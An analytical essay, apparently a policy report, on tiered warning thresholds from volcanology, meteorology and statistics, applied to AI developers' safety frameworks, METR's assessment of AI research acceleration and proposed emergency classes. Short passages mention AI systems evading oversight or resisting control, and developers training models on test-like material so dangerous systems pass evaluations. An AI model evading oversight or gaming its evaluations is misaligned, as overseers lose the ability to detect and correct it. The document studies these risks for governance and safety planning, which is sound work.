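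Adding a good middle level also raises the threshold for the halt, here from 10.5% to 16.4%. Between those two figures, a developer that would otherwise have halted should slow down instead. This saves money if the slowdown works as well as people think. If the developer believes the slowdown leaves a loss of 600 but it really leaves 950, it will choose the slowdown at 16% and face an expected cost of 162, compared with 108 for a halt. A weak middle level can do a lot of harm if people postpone the halt because of it, though it does little if everyone knows it is weak.

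The remaining loss reflects the timing condition, that a response must finish before the harm arrives. If a halt came so late that it left a loss of 500 instead of 50, it would become the best choice only at 90%.

### Putting numbers on an evacuation

Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, applied the rule to the evacuation of the area around Vesuvius. They wrote the threshold as

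p > (R/V) / E

R is the economic loss per evacuated person, estimated at about €8,000 for three months away from home and work. V is what society is willing to pay to save a life, and E is the share of evacuees whose lives the evacuation would save if the volcano erupted.

They based V on an Italian programme that offered families €30,000 to move out of the danger zone, or about €8,600 per person at 3.5 people per family. They estimated that a resident had roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption over the next 40 years, so the offer came to about €860,000 per life saved. They rounded this down to €800,000, which makes R/V about 1%. They took E as 10%, because simulations suggested that flows of hot gas and ash would cover 10% to 20% of the area and some people would not have left in time. The threshold for evacuation is then 1% divided by 10%, or 10%.

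Many volcanologists would want more certainty than that. Marzocchi and Woo report that in emergency exercises near Naples and Auckland, some scientists tended to call for evacuation only when the probability of eruption was reasonably high. At a 10% chance of eruption, nine in ten evacuations would be false alarms. These hurt a scientist's reputation, but the formula doesn't account for that.

The formula can also produce separate thresholds for different groups. If frail people were twice as likely to die in an eruption, E would be 20% for them and they should leave when the probability of an eruption reaches 5%. Cheap preparations, such as putting emergency services on alert or reserving buses, make sense at even lower probabilities. If many residents refused to leave, E would fall and the threshold would rise, because the evacuation would save fewer lives for each person it displaced.

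Marzocchi and Woo also found a level that officials would probably never have reason to use. Some volcanologists wanted the plan to cover an outer zone that only a very large eruption would reach. About one eruption in ten would be that large, so even if an eruption were certain, the probability of danger there would be only about 10%. Evacuating the zone would be worthwhile only if leaving would save the lives of more than a tenth of its residents, which Marzocchi and Woo thought unlikely.

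The thresholds depend heavily on the inputs. For the Auckland volcanic field, *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* gives four thresholds for the probability that an eruption affects a given place, ranging from 0.3%, for a one-month evacuation and a life valued at NZ$4.46 million, to 2.0%, for three months and NZ$1.8 million. The difference comes from the value placed on a life and the length of the evacuation, not anything about the volcano. This supports Papale's argument that officials with a political mandate should choose the thresholds.

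### Turning a probability into an instrument reading

So far we have assumed that the decision-maker knows the probability. In practice, people have only a reading that is usually, but not always, higher when there is danger. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar, describes how to choose the level at which such a reading should trigger action.

Suppose a developer tests AI systems, and 5% of them are dangerous. Safe systems score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no trigger separates the two groups perfectly. By Bayes' rule, a score of x multiplies the odds of danger by e^(2x−2). The slowdown's threshold of 2.5% corresponds to a score of 0.64, and the halt's threshold of 16.4% to a score of 1.66.

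| Trigger | Score | Safe systems above it (false alarms) | Dangerous systems below it (missed alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 0.64 | 26% | 9% |
| Halt, with a slowdown available | 1.66 | 5% | 37% |
| Halt, as the only response | 1.40 | 8% | 27% |

Lowering a trigger reduces missed alarms but adds false ones, and only a better test can reduce both. Two levels let the developer balance these errors differently for each response. A slowdown disrupts development relatively little, so it is worth imposing on a quarter of the safe systems to catch nine in ten of the dangerous ones. A halt is much more disruptive, so it should require a higher score, and the slowdown still applies to most of the dangerous systems that the halt misses.

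How much the middle level saves depends on the quality of the test.

| What the developer knows | Expected cost, halt only | Expected cost, slowdown and halt |
|---|---|---|
| Only that 5% of systems are dangerous | 50 | 40 |
| The test score | 26.8 | 24.3 |
| Exactly which systems are dangerous | 7.5 | 7.5 |

A developer with perfect knowledge would halt the dangerous systems and leave the rest alone, so a slowdown would add nothing. A slowdown helps most when there is no test at all. The figures come from an invented example, but the reason applies more widely. An intermediate response is a hedge against uncertainty, so people who know what is coming don't need one. A reactor's protection system operates with close to that level of certainty.

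Real forecasters make the same trade-off. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts based on fixed risk measures* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) compared two Australian systems that forecast heavy rain at 110 places over two years. One was automatic, and meteorologists edited the other by hand. The following figures come from the paper's counts for rain above 50 millimetres in a day.

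| | Automatic | Edited by meteorologists |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain with a warning | 228 | 346 |
| Missed alarms | 296 | 178 |
| False alarms | 205 | 531 |

The meteorologists had 118 fewer missed alarms than the automatic system but 326 more false ones. The researchers counted a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm and gave four times as much weight to errors about rain above 100 millimetres. With these weights, the two systems scored almost the same. A town that considered a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would prefer the meteorologists, and one that considered the two errors equally bad would prefer the automatic system.

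Taggart and colleagues show that a service's counts of misses and false alarms can be misleading about how it weighs the two errors. If forecasters give accurate probabilities for a rare event and warn whenever the probability exceeds 50%, they treat the two errors as equally bad, but they will still have more misses than false alarms. This is because forecasts vary less than the weather does, so extreme events happen more often than confident forecasts of them.

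### Scoring forecasters who use several levels

An organisation that has chosen its thresholds also needs to check whether staff apply them well, but a poor measure of performance can change how staff behave. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology aims each year to warn of at least 70% of dangerous fire weather and to keep false alarms to at most 40% of warnings. Taggart and colleagues point out that if a region has easily met the first target near the end of the year but has too many false alarms, its forecasters could best meet both targets by warning only when almost certain. The Gerrity score, a common alternative, can instead encourage warnings at very low probabilities. For an event that happens 1% of the time, forecasters would score best by warning whenever its probability passed 1%.

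Their own method sets fixed penalties based on the cost of each error. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) illustrates a later version with an imaginary town on a river. Each threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss.

| River height | What floods | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Warn at a probability of |
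|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | A low road | Equal | 50% |
| 4 metres | Low-lying areas, closing the primary school | 3 times | 25% |
| 6 metres | Much of the town, cutting off a third of it | 4 times | 20% |

At the 6-metre level, the penalty is 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of such a flood expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 if she warns and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 if she doesn't. At a 10% chance, the expected penalties are 0.18 and 0.08. She gets the best expected score by following the 20% threshold honestly, whatever happened earlier in the year. The town can also give more weight to the decisions that matter most. In the example, residents rate the three levels 1, 3 and 10 in importance.

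A warning system can miss danger if it considers each category of severity separately. Suppose a service issues its lowest warning when any one category of weather reaches a probability of 10%. If moderate, severe and extreme weather each have a 9% chance, it issues no warning, although there is a 27% chance of at least moderate weather. Yet it would issue a warning for an 11% chance of moderate weather with no chance of anything worse. Taggart and Wilke avoid this by defining each category as "at least this bad", so that the probability of severe weather also counts towards the moderate category.

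The two papers differ on whether each level should have its own threshold probability. In 2021, Taggart and colleagues advised public services against separate thresholds. In one of their examples, the lower warning requires a probability of 90% and the higher one only 10%, while the forecast gives an 84% chance of at least moderate conditions and a 16% chance of severe ones. The best choices are then no warning or the higher warning, never the lower one, even though moderate conditions are the most likely outcome. This is the same problem as falling switching points. Taggart and Wilke allow thresholds to differ, as in the flood example, and have forecasters issue the highest warning that any category justifies. US nuclear plants choose an emergency class similarly.

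### Adding up evidence over time

Most warning systems receive a series of readings. Suppose evaluators test an AI system every week and initially think there is a 2% chance that it is dangerous. A dangerous system fails the test 60% of the time and a safe one 30% of the time, so each failure doubles the odds of danger. The probability rises to 3.9% after one failure, 7.5% after two, 14.0% after three and 24.6% after four. With the thresholds from the earlier example, the developer should slow down after the first failure and halt after the fourth. A pass reduces the odds by three sevenths, so if the system passed after two failures, the probability would fall from 7.5% to 4.5%.

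This calculation treats each week's result as new evidence. If all four failures came from the same badly written test, they would provide little more evidence than one failure. Evaluators who repeat a similar test many times can become far too confident in either direction.

The mathematician Abraham Wald developed a formal test of this kind in the 1940s for inspecting military supplies. To keep false alarms to about 5% and misses to about 10%, the inspector keeps testing until the results are either 18 times as likely under danger as under safety, or about 9.5 times as likely under safety as under danger. In the weekly example, five failures in a row would be enough to end the test. Such a test usually needs fewer readings than one with a fixed number, because clear cases end early.

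Wald's test suits a batch of goods that is either sound or faulty throughout, but a volcano or an AI system can be safe for months and then change. Suppose evaluators keep a running total, adding 1 for each failure and subtracting 0.8 for each pass, and raise the alarm at 4. After ten passes the total is −8, and it would take 12 failures in a row to reach the alarm. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a total that never falls below zero, so that four failures in a row would be enough however good the earlier record was. This produces more false alarms over a long period, because the total is never more than 4 below the alarm level.

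### When it pays to wait

Better evidence may be on the way, and waiting for it could avoid an unnecessary halt. Marzocchi and Woo considered officials who have already passed the threshold for evacuation but would like to see the next scientific bulletin. By waiting, they may discover that the threat is falling and save the cost of evacuating. If it is rising, they will have left some people with too little time to get out. Under the rule that Marzocchi and Woo derive, officials should go now if

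extra share of people left behind > odds that the threat falls × C/L

If the odds of the threat falling are even and C/L is 10%, officials should evacuate at once if waiting would leave more than an extra 10% of people behind. If the threat has been rising steadily and the odds of it falling are only one to four, that threshold is 2.5%. Roads around Naples could easily jam, so Marzocchi and Woo would usually advise against waiting to evacuate people there, particularly those who are elderly or sick.

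An intermediate response can make waiting safer. Suppose the developer who can choose either a slowdown or a halt faces a 30% probability of danger, well above the halt threshold. A test due next month will show for certain whether the system is dangerous, and halting now would lose the full 100 even if the test found no danger. Whether to halt now or wait then depends on the chance that a dangerous system would cause harm before the result arrives.

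| What the developer does until the result | Expected cost if that chance is 20% | If it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 96 | 198 |
| Slows down | 82 | 136 |
| Halts now | 115 | 115 |

Slowing down is the best choice when that chance is between about 8% and 44%, even though the probability of danger is nearly twice the usual threshold for a halt. Below 8%, carrying on until the result is slightly better, and above 44% the developer should halt now. If the slowdown also delayed the harm, it would be better still. But this assumes that a test will soon settle the question. If next month's result would be no clearer than this month's, the developer gains nothing by waiting and should use the ordinary thresholds.

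### Setting a lower threshold for leaving a level

An estimate that hovers around a threshold can make a level switch on and off. Suppose the slowdown applies whenever the estimated probability exceeds 2.5%, and eight weekly estimates are 2.4, 2.7, 2.3, 2.6, 3.2, 2.4, 2.2 and 2.7%. The developer would start or stop the slowdown five times, perhaps only because of noise.

Hysteresis, a lower threshold for leaving a level than for entering it, prevents this. If the costs in the example apply to each week, slowing down for one week saves 400p − 10 compared with carrying on. If every change of course costs 2, starting a slowdown is worthwhile when 400p − 10 is more than 2, or p is above 3%. Ending one is worthwhile when carrying on would save more than 2, or p is below 2%. With the same eight estimates, the developer slows down once, in the fifth week, and stays slowed. A higher switching cost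 would widen the gap between the two thresholds.

In this version the slowdown also starts later than it would if switching carried no penalty. A designer who worried mainly about missed alarms could keep the entry threshold at 2.5% and lower only the exit threshold. Volcano observatory staff do something similar when they raise alert levels faster than they lower them.

Taggart and colleagues studied the related problem of warnings that forecasters issue early and then withdraw. They assumed that withdrawing an early rain warning was 15 times as bad as issuing the warning only at the standard time, a day later. The threshold at the standard time was a 25% chance of heavy rain, but the best threshold for the early warning was about 35% for the automatic forecasts and 40% for the edited ones. The automatic forecasts needed a smaller increase because they changed less from one day to the next.

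This conflicts with the advice to set early levels at low probabilities, but how much depends on what the early level triggers. A low threshold makes sense if the level only puts staff on standby, because withdrawing it does little harm. But if the public has been told to expect a flood, people may trust the service somewhat less after a withdrawal.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

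The cost-loss model assumes that everyone responds to a warning. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith let the response depend on the record of false alarms. The villagers in the fable stopped coming when about two thirds of the alarms had been false, although a cost-benefit analysis might have justified responding even if 90% had been false. If people behave like the villagers, forecasters can do more good by setting the warning threshold above C/L.

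Suppose forecasters see 20 storms with a 15% chance of severe damage and five with an 80% chance. About three of the first group and four of the second will cause severe damage. If forecasters warn of all 25, about 18 warnings will be false. If only half the residents still respond, the warnings do as much good as full protection against 3.5 damaging storms. If forecasters warn of only the five riskier storms and 95% of residents respond, the warnings do as much good as full protection against 3.8, and people take precautions far less often. The higher threshold does better here because so many of the damaging storms were easy to foresee. Roulston and Smith likewise find the largest gain when confident forecasts are common and people are moderately intolerant of false alarms.

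Experiments suggest that false alarms make people less likely to follow warnings, though the effect is not very large. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. PreventionWeb reports that false alarms made participants less likely to follow the advice. Taggart and colleagues describe this effect as moderate, and smaller than the benefit of giving people a clear probability with the forecast.

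Evidence from real warnings is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern US and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took protective action. On average, residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and the share they believed were false was unrelated to the actual share in their county. Other studies have found that people who had experienced more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

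The laboratory and survey results may differ because laboratory participants get clearer feedback. A participant who salts the roads learns within seconds whether it was necessary, while someone who shelters from a tornado may never find out whether one touched down a few miles away. By that reasoning, false alarms would do more damage among people who see every outcome and bear the burden of every response, such as the staff of an AI company during repeated slowdowns. But no one has tested this, and the studies concern fairly minor precautions.

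Even users who don't lose trust may learn the wrong lesson from a run of luck. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models people who learn from past outcomes instead of calculating probabilities. They benefit less from forecasts than the standard model predicts, and the shortfall is greatest when protection is neither very cheap nor very expensive compared with the loss.

### Where the model breaks down

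Officials need a probability to use the formulas, but experts may not agree on one for a new danger. If officials can decide how to weight the experts' estimates, they can use the weighted average, because expected costs rise linearly with the probability. Suppose instead that experts put the probability between 1% and 20%, and officials can't decide how to weight the estimates. They then need another rule, such as one based on regret, which is the difference between the cost of a response and the cost of the best response at the true probability.

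| Response | Expected cost at 1% | Expected cost at 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 200 | 90 |
| Slowdown | 16 | 130 | 20 |
| Halt | 100.5 | 110 | 90.5 |

The slowdown has by far the smallest maximum regret, but the halt has the smallest loss in the worst case. Minimizing either one is reasonable, and more research on the danger won't show which to prefer. Disagreement about probabilities is still a fairly good reason to have a middle level, provided that level works.

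Minimising average cost over many nights makes sense for the grower because she can lose one crop and carry on, but this reasoning doesn't extend to irreversible losses. A society that accepted a 1% chance each year of a disaster it could not recover from would have about a 40% chance of suffering one within 50 years, and it would have no later years over which to average the loss. Even for ordinary weather, the average can hide the worst outcomes. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, examines how far forecasts reduce them.

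Raising the loss in the formula doesn't solve this. If all the losses in the developer's example were a thousand times larger, the slowdown would begin at a probability of 0.0025% and the halt at about 0.016%. Nobody can tell such small probabilities apart for a danger without a track record, so the decision would depend on which one someone chose to enter. A very large loss also makes nearly any precaution look worthwhile, including those that do irreversible harm, as a long evacuation can.

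Finally, in the model, the choice of threshold doesn't affect the danger. That is true of frost, but investors may sell early because they expect a trading halt, and companies may adapt if they know which score will stop their work. Suppose a developer trains its systems on material resembling the test, and the average score of dangerous systems falls from 2 to 1 although they are just as dangerous. At the halt trigger of 1.66, the share of dangerous systems that escape a halt doubles, from 37% to 74%. Safe systems score as before, so the false alarm rate stays at 5% and the test appears to work as well as it did. Regulators could keep some tests secret or change them often, but developers would then find it harder to predict when they would have to stop and to prepare for it.

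## Capability thresholds and emergency plans at AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have set their own thresholds, and in 2026 they began to reach them. They publish these thresholds in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. A framework lists dangerous things a model might be able to do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the company commits to having stronger safeguards ready once a model can do them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal framework that pairs a limit on each measure of risk with a standard for safeguards. If the risk reaches its limit and the safeguards can't meet the standard, the company should pause development or release until they do.

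### Thresholds for models and levels for emergencies

A capability threshold sets standing requirements for a model. A model that can plan a cyberattack keeps that ability, so the safeguards have to stay for as long as anyone uses it. An emergency level, by contrast, describes a situation, which can get worse or end. For example, an Alert declared over a power loss at a nuclear plant ends once staff have restored the power.

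*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes building codes, which prevent fires, from fire escapes, which limit the losses. A building needs fire-resistant walls every day, but people use the fire escape only during a fire. An AI developer would have an emergency if someone stole a model, or if the model began acting outside anyone's control, even if its test scores had not changed since the day before.

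Capability thresholds avoid several problems of older warning systems. A model rarely loses an ability, so a developer has little use for a sunset date or a lower threshold for leaving a level. But the developer also gets no practice at declaring an emergency, handing over to a response team or deciding that the danger has passed.

### What three developers promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. High models require safeguards before release, and Critical models also require them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", each with its own security standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

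| Threshold | Trigger | Main safeguard | Promise to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | The model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security | No |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Fully automated AI research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development too | Yes, until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level |
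| Google DeepMind, research acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress | Stronger security and a reviewed safety case | A hold is possible, not promised |
| Google DeepMind, research automation | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still stronger security and a reviewed safety case | A hold is possible, not promised |
| Google DeepMind, loss of control | The model could evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control | Automated monitoring of its reasoning | A hold is possible, not promised |
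| Anthropic, automated research | A model could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Close monitoring of AI development, security research and alignment tests | No unconditional promise |

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so OpenAI's entries may change.

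Anthropic made a firmer commitment in the first version of its policy, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one above them that had the required safeguards and had passed a second assessment.

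Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause by one company may hand the lead to a less careful one, but this condition makes the decision to stop depend on Anthropic's competitive position, which is unrelated to how dangerous the model is. A similar rule in the nuclear industry would let a plant keep a reactor running because a neighbouring plant had not shut down its own.

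Anthropic lists four versions of the policy between late February and late May 2026, and a fifth followed in July. One of the changes revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Frequent revision is reasonable while the science is still developing, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most versions showing the changes. But frequent revision also lets a company move a threshold as its models approach it, which a nuclear plant can't do as freely.

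### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in that field. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI kept the full abilities for a small group of testers.

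Under the 2025 framework, Critical requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so a company that has its safeguards ready may continue. OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra in August while it strengthened its controls. The designation set conditions on how OpenAI could develop and release the model, so it was not equivalent to a General Emergency.

The High level did give OpenAI lead time in this case. The company had seven months between the first High model and the first Critical one to work out what the Critical level required. That lead time does not settle whether the restrictions are good enough. OpenAI both sells the model and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, and no outside authority had to approve the release.

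### A threshold for the speed of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is closer to an emergency level than most, because it partly concerns the pace of progress across many models, which can rise or fall. The threshold is also hard to measure. Under the definition given in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year. It has to compare the current pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to the research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

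Doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of training methods, so their growth rates add up. If better methods supplied half to two thirds of past growth, and compute kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for total growth to double. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

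Research requires both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up would take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates roughly ten times as much, after allowing for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. On the same assumptions, AI that doubled each researcher's speed would speed up overall progress by only about 21% to 28%.

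Estimates of AI's effect on a single company can differ widely depending on what they measure. Anthropic staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. The company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it did between 2021 and 2024. From that figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A threshold based on code or on output per researcher would have been crossed well before one based on progress, so a developer has to specify which measure it is using.

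### How the estimate crept towards two

In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risk did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions in a staff survey, and to an argument that did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automation was complete.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

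METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Both "less than two" and "about two" fairly described 1.97, but only "less than two" meant that no action was required.

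| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimate or finding |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2 |
| September | Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| 2 November | Anthropic's stock-market filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | About 1.9 |
| 9 November | Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
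| 10 November | Anthropic's amended filing | Threshold met, based on expectations |

The September estimate comes from Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate was a minimum, so it did not rule out a factor of 2. But Anthropic still had not designated any current model as over the threshold, and it did not remove a line saying so from its filing until 10 November.

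### Whether METR measured the same thing

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an unusually close look at a company's internal data. Over 11 weeks between August and October, METR reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute and staffing figures, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

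That range leaves open whether Anthropic has passed 2. Treated as a rough probability distribution, it implies something like a 40% chance that the true factor is above 2. The team was less certain overall than the range suggests and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Under the cost-loss rule, even a 40% chance could justify a precaution with only minor drawbacks.

The result also depends on choices about the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Zvi notes that counting Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump and otherwise steady progress.

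METR's figure is close to the one Anthropic's policy calls for, but METR compared the current pace with the average between March 2024 and October 2025, while the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI helped much. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on average and 12 in their best long stretch, and now gain 19. The current pace is 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best stretch. Comparing with the average can also understate how much AI has sped up progress. If AI had already contributed one of those 10 points, the pace without it would have been 9, and the current pace would be 2.1 times that.

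METR also limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers and are easier to train for than messy real work. It measured progress that had already happened, whereas Anthropic may count progress it expects.

The two agree better on the cause. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, though it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. That would satisfy the requirement for a substantial contribution. But a new kind of model can also speed up progress without AI having done the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

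METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new data came in. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Her conclusion is plausible, but the public numbers are not enough to establish it.

Those numbers are also the weaker part of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers go faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of its conclusions matched his own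 and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. The reason for the redactions is serious, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to do so, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

Anthropic based its 10 November determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. The document from the day before covers only Mythos 5.2, so the two can both be correct.

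There is a good case for letting a forecast trigger the threshold, as the NRC does with its emergency classes, because a benchmark can reveal faster progress only after researchers have built the faster-improving models. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

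Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company was about to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about its risks. This requirement may have overcome some of the usual reluctance to declare a level, though the filing alone isn't enough to establish why Anthropic acted when it did.

A US nuclear plant that declares a General Emergency starts actions that staff and officials planned years earlier. When Anthropic declared its threshold met, it said that it was still "evaluating the implications", though its policy contains plans for this stage. Under a plan called "eyes on everything", Anthropic would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models have the goals it intended,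 and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

None of these measures is a halt, and a careful company would want to take most of them before reaching the threshold. On 30 November Anthropic added a short waiting period before it uses new models to improve later ones, which slows the process directly. But the policy had not tied the waiting period to the threshold in advance, so nobody could have predicted that crossing the threshold would lead to it.

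### How an outside group graded the promises

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

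They found that most companies write about pausing in phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often don't make clear who has the final say. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many use words such as "severe" without saying how severity would be measured.

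Vague wording can protect a company legally. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but a company that promised only to consider a pause can hardly violate its framework by not pausing. The law therefore makes a firm promise riskier than a weak one, which is presumably the opposite of what legislators wanted.

The reviewers checked whether a document contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. The reviewers published their grades in 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, so the grades don't show how the current versions compare.

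### Proposals closer to emergency levels

A developer with a complete framework would still need an emergency plan. Gruetzemacher's three severity classes for loss of control are the nearest equivalent to nuclear emergency classes. For an AI system that resists, the Class 0 response is to monitor more closely and isolate the affected systems. At Class 1, governments would shut down parts of networks, deny the system compute and coordinate internationally. At Class 2, they would shut down power and other critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

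Gruetzemacher would relax these measures only once authorities have removed the threat, rather than after a set time as in a market halt, because a system that they have only contained could start again.

The scheme leaves out detection and verification, so it has levels and actions but no triggers. The companies' frameworks have triggers, which experts have argued over for months, but few actions beyond standing safeguards. Combining the documents wouldn't be enough to connect these triggers to the scheme's actions, because a test score that shows what a model can do doesn't show whether it has escaped.

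China's emergency law divides disaster management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee applied the same four phases to generative AI in guidance that also sorts incidents into four levels of severity. A separate voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight before work continues, and "red lines", which can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

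Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and keep frameworks with thresholds. They place both requirements in the first two phases, prevention and early warning. This division is sensible because it doesn't use capability thresholds as emergency levels. But existing Chinese rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security problems, and the four incident levels have not yet been used in a catastrophe.

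Western rules focus on reporting. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California gives them 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A US nuclear plant must report an emergency within 15 minutes of declaring it. AI incidents may take longer to understand than nuclear ones, but a two-day limit would be of little use if an incident spread in hours.

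Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government AGI project, staff would report every quarter, whenever the project increased its effective compute (which includes gains in efficiency) by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Urgent reports would go through a fast channel like CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to warn the president of threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

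The plan would give a board the legal authority to block new training runs or wider permissions for AI systems. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants response plans prepared in advance for events such as the theft of a model or the discovery of an unacceptable risk. The board could act sooner than a government that has to persuade several rival companies. But it would be part of a project created to build AGI quickly, so its members might face the same pressure not to stop.

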